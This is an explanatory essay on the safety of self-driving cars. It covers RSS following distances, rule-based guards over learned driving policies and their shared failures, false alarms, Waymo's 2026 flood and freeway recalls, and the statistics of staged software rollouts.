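The best-known rule for following another car comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017 at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes at *b*_max, the hardest braking anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind accelerates at *a* for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*_min. If the car behind is travelling at *v* and the one ahead at *u*, the smallest gap that prevents a collision is

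*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b*_min − *u*²/2*b*_max.

Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), the response time is half a second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 and 8. Then

*d* = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developer assumes its own car will brake at 7 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 12 metres. If the car ahead might hit something and stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 40 metres. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash as long as other drivers behave within the stated limits, so it doesn't require 40 metres. A developer who cites RSS in a safety case therefore has to defend those limits.

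Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use a simpler version of the formula that leaves out acceleration during the response time, which gives about 21.6 metres for the same values. The omission is defensible because their guard cuts the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away. But two developers can therefore both claim to follow RSS while keeping different distances.

### When both fail together

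Suppose that the policy makes a potentially fatal error once in 100,000 hours and that the guard misses one error in 1,000. If the guard's misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, both fail once in

100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million hours.

A guard is attractive mainly because engineers might be able to test each part to its own standard, whereas they could never test the whole car for 100 million hours.

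Now suppose that 1% of the policy's errors have a cause that also defeats the guard, such as low sun blinding a camera they share. The guard misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate is

1/100,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 9.1 million hours,

about eleven times worse. In general, if the policy fails at rate *p*, the guard misses a share *q* of ordinary errors, and a share β of errors defeats both, the combined rate is *p*(β + (1 − β)*q*). The value of β soon matters more than anything else:

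| Share of policy errors that defeat both | Uncaught errors per billion hours |
|---|---|
| No guard at all | 10,000 |
| 0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 5% | 510 |

Human drivers in America cause about 275 deaths per billion hours. Assuming every uncaught error killed one person, the car's rate would be well below the human rate if 1% of its errors had a shared cause, and well above it if 5% did. Improving the guard barely helps once shared causes account for most uncaught errors. In the 1% case, a guard that missed only one ordinary error in 10,000 would reduce uncaught errors by 8%.

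There is good reason to expect a policy and its guard to fail from shared causes. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built gets most of its information from the policy's network, so both may miss a pedestrian the network fails to detect. They reduce this problem by letting radar trigger braking for any solid object, whether or not the network recognises it. In one test the policy mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard overrode it. But the policy uses the same radar, so a faulty unit could still affect both.

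Using different sensors doesn't remove every shared cause of failure either. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a crash in May 2026 in which a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the Waymo drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A guard that considered only what was visible at that moment would have allowed the car to proceed, however good its cameras were.

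Even separate teams tend to make related mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder to handle.

It is also hard to measure how often the policy and guard fail together. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%, the developer needs to observe about 300 policy errors and find that the guard caught every one. At one error per 100,000 hours and an average of 25 mph, a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles to collect that many. Waymo would need over three and a half years to do this at 4 million miles a week. Engineers can provoke errors much faster in simulation, but they choose the causes and may omit one that makes both the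 policy and the guard fail.

### How much the remaining errors matter

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how such errors lead to accidents. It divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The rates at which cars move between states come from recorded human driving. The paper then assumes various failure rates and computes the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving.

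With perfect perception and a policy that failed on average once per 100,000 hours spent dealing with hazards, the chance of an accident was over 3%. At one failure per million hours, it was well below 1%. These failure rates cover the policy and its safety monitor together, so a monitor that caught nine in ten of the policy's errors could lower the rate from the first figure to the second.

When Popov and colleagues varied several kinds of failure at once, the results fell into two groups, determined almost entirely by this rate. How often the car overlooked a hazard made little difference. But these runs assumed that the car overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000, always notices it soon afterwards, and can't have an accident in the meantime. Real perception errors may be more common and more harmful, so they could matter more than these runs suggest. The failure rates are also assumed rather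 than measured, so the model is better for deciding which part to improve than for estimating how safe a particular car is.

### What a guard costs

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their guard in simulation on TFv6, a strong end-to-end driving model, without changing the model's weights. The test used 100 short routes with rare hazards and 100 matching routes where the same hazards looked unfamiliar.

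| | Policy alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped in scenarios that were unfamiliar to the policy but slightly reduced performance in familiar ones. On another benchmark, made up of familiar scenarios, the guard lowered the share of clean completions from 99.0% to 94.8%.

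The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If the percentages are out of 300 runs, three on each unfamiliar route, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance. The completion rates for the policy alone come from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself, so a difference in set-up could explain some of the gain in completion rate.

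This guard can slow the car and limit its steering, but it can't plan a better route. In one test, the policy steered into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remained, and the guard stopped the car. The simulation recorded this as a delay instead of a collision, but on a real road, a car stopped in the oncoming lane endangers everyone coming the other way.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of guards that can veto the actions of robots and vehicles, defines a guard's false block rate as the share of acceptable actions it blocks. It also notes that a correct veto counts only if it arrives before the action becomes irreversible. This limits how long a guard can gather evidence, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

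Even a tiny false block rate can cause frequent needless braking across a fleet. If the guard checks the policy ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly blocks one safe command in a million, each car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at 25 mph spends 160,000 hours on the road, so it brakes needlessly about 5,760 times a week. In the same week, the policy makes only 1.6 of the errors the guard is meant to catch.

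That is 3,600 false alarms for every real one. If more than one in 3,600 of those false alarms led to an equally bad crash, perhaps because a truck was following too closely, the guard would do more harm than good.

### Rules against learned judgement

Mobileye and Tesla have drawn opposite conclusions from this trade-off. In its 2017 paper, Mobileye treats both missing a danger and braking for a "ghost", a danger that isn't there, as errors the developer has to limit. It has since proposed an architecture in which one system plans, another checks the plan, and a fallback drives if the check fails. Mobileye also argues that it can test separate camera and radar-and-lidar systems to a much lower standard each, because the car fails only if both do. This argument multiplies the two failure rates, as in the earlier example, so it holds only to the extent that the systems fail independently.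 Waymo also uses a separate layer to check each path its learned model proposes.

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, by contrast, described a single end-to-end network that replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended this approach by arguing that human judgement is very hard to write down as rules. His example was a car that could either drive through a large puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane. A fixed rule against crossing the line would sometimes be wrong, whereas a network can learn from how people handle such situations.

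Elluswamy is right about the puddle, but his argument is much weaker for driving into a wall. It takes no subtle judgement to say that a car shouldn't do that, and a rule against it doesn't have to cover anything else. Tesla's cars have automatic emergency braking, which could serve as a crude guard. However, the cars rely on cameras alone, so any such check shares its main sensor with the policy, and Tesla has published little about how often the check and the policy fail together.

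False alarms can also tempt a developer to weaken a guard. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and that the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Uber was relying on the human behind the wheel, who was looking at a phone. A safety case that relies on a guard should include its false alarms as well as its misses, because false alarms affect whether the developer will keep the guard switched on.

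### Counting the hazards that have a barrier

A guard also covers only the hazards its rules describe. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey that covers robots as well as cars, propose a way to make the rest visible. The developer lists the critical hazards from its risk assessment and calculates

coverage = critical hazards with a barrier independent of the policy ÷ all critical hazards.

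Coverage is the share of critical hazards that have a barrier that works without relying on the learned policy. Examples of such barriers include a mechanical limit, a separately enforced speed limit and an independently tested guard. If 14 of 20 critical hazards have such a barrier, coverage is 70%.

The number is most useful when the developer retrains the policy. For the six hazards without a barrier, the old evidence may no longer hold, so the developer has to collect new evidence that the policy handles them. For the other 14, the developer mainly needs to recheck the barriers when the sensors, the timing or the operational design domain changes. Retraining can still matter for these 14, because if the new policy makes a hundred times as many errors, the guard has a hundred times as many chances to miss one.

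Yang and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't measure the remaining risk. It gives every hazard the same weight, even though the six without barriers could account for most of the deaths. It also doesn't account for unlisted hazards or how well each barrier works. Still, a developer could calculate it in an afternoon from documents it should already have, and a regulator could ask for the list it is based on.

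### Waymo's flooded roads

When neither the policy nor a guard can handle a hazard, the developer can keep the cars away from it. The expected number of deaths is *rn*, where *r* is the death rate per mile and *n* is the number of miles driven. Restricting where the cars drive can lower *r*, and running fewer cars lowers *n*.

Suppose that 1% of miles are driven in heavy storms and that those miles are 100 times as dangerous as the others. Storm miles then account for about half of all harm, so the developer can roughly halve the harm by giving up that 1%. But if the developer recognises only 80% of the storm miles in time, the harm falls by about 40%.

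Waymo used this approach in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept going. WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that a creek carried it off and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

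The sensors had worked, but Waymo's separate layer for checking paths evidently either had no rule against this path or didn't apply it. Such a rule isn't easy to write, because a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would itself cause crashes.

Waymo restricted operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It then recalled all 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one.

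The restriction failed a month later. More than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour on 20 May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), and an empty Waymo got stuck in a flooded road. The restriction relied on weather warnings, but The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued its flash flood warning. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio was already closed.

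### Waymo's freeway construction zones

The same thing happened on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it had found and dealt with the causes.

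Waymo sent out new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improves how the cars recognise construction zones and gives those zones more priority over other freeway hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which protects workers. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July, so it probably operated on a small scale for the first weeks.

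The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed its operations on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, and the company tightened the limits again over the next two days. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States and filed another recall, but was still working on a remedy.

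Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, but the spring and autumn recalls describe only 24 entries in total. Even if none of the 24 had ended in a collision, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the collision rate at one in eight entries. The true limit is higher, since the entries weren't independent. Five happened on one day and seven on another.

These restrictions differed in how much they depended on recognising the danger. Waymo could avoid closed lanes or roads about to flood only if it knew where they were, and sometimes it didn't, whereas it needed only a map to avoid freeways altogether. The broad restriction rules out more trips, but it is a much better basis for a safety argument until the developer has shown that the correction works.

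### Releasing a little at a time

Developers can also limit harm by sending a new release to a few cars first. Popov and colleagues describe this as common practice. They cite an argument by Bishop and colleagues that it is unavoidable, because any claim of very high reliability has a real chance of being wrong.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting in shadow mode, where the new release computes its actions but doesn't control anything. The developer then gives it control of a small fleet, compares it with the old release in each kind of scenario, and uses thresholds set in advance to decide whether to expand the rollout or return to the old release.

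A rollout small enough to be unlikely to kill anyone is also unlikely to reveal a fatal fault through a death. This is because the expected number of deaths, *rn*, nearly equals the chance of seeing one when *rn* is small. The developer therefore needs warning indicators, events that are much more common than deaths and tend to come before them.

Suppose a fault kills someone once in 20 million miles, about four and a half times the human rate, and causes 200 near misses for each death:

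| Miles on the new release | Expected deaths | Expected near misses | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 2 million | 0.1 | 20 | 150 |
| 20 million | 1 | 200 | 15 |

After the first 2 million miles, a developer that tracks near misses has 20 events to investigate, while the expected number of deaths is 0.1, so counting only deaths would reveal almost nothing. If the developer had sent the release straight to a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the fault would have caused a death every five weeks on average.

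The count still has to be compared with the old release's. If the old release had 10 near misses over the same 2 million miles, the increase is 10, with a typical error of √30, or about 5.5, so it might be chance. Pausing the rollout would still be reasonable, because a pause does little harm compared with what a fault might cause.

Useful indicators don't have to involve other road users. Yang and colleagues describe a camera update that leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but raises its slowest reaction times from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past a limit of 100. They would stop the rollout and restore the old version without waiting for an accident. In a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the extra 56 milliseconds would add about 0.8 metres to the stopping distance, which could be enough to hit somebody.

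They also propose an alarm score that combines delays like this with unsafe distances, human interventions and calibration errors. The score stays at zero until one of these four measures crosses its threshold, so a developer who wants earlier warning has to watch the underlying trends. A score of zero also provides no evidence about dangers that none of the four would detect.

### What a small rollout misses

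A corrected release sometimes has to go out quickly. Waymo's school bus correction reached the whole fleet in twelve days, when its cars were driving roughly 2 million miles a week, or about 3.4 million miles over that period. Even if the new software had driven all of those miles without a death, the upper limit on the software's death rate would have been about 80 times the human rate.

More miles in the same place don't always show whether a policy will be safe in a wider release. Cars driving in Phoenix in June don't encounter ice. Developers can't learn from fifty cars what happens when hundreds stall at once in a power cut, or when hundreds all request remote assistance together. A cautious developer is also likely to begin on slow, familiar streets, which keeps the early risk down but produces little evidence about fast roads, where a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

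Warning indicators work well for a danger the car encounters every day and nearly always survives, such as a sudden cut-in, but badly for rare situations. In the earlier example of a person lying in the road, the car has nine near misses for each collision, but it encounters such a person only once in 10 million miles. A rollout of 2 million miles therefore has an 82% chance of including no such encounter, and so no near misses to count.

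The flood recall may be a real case of this. It covers systems produced as far back as March 2022. If they had the fault from the start, Waymo's cars drove more than 150 million driverless miles with it before one of them ended up in a creek and the company declared a defect.
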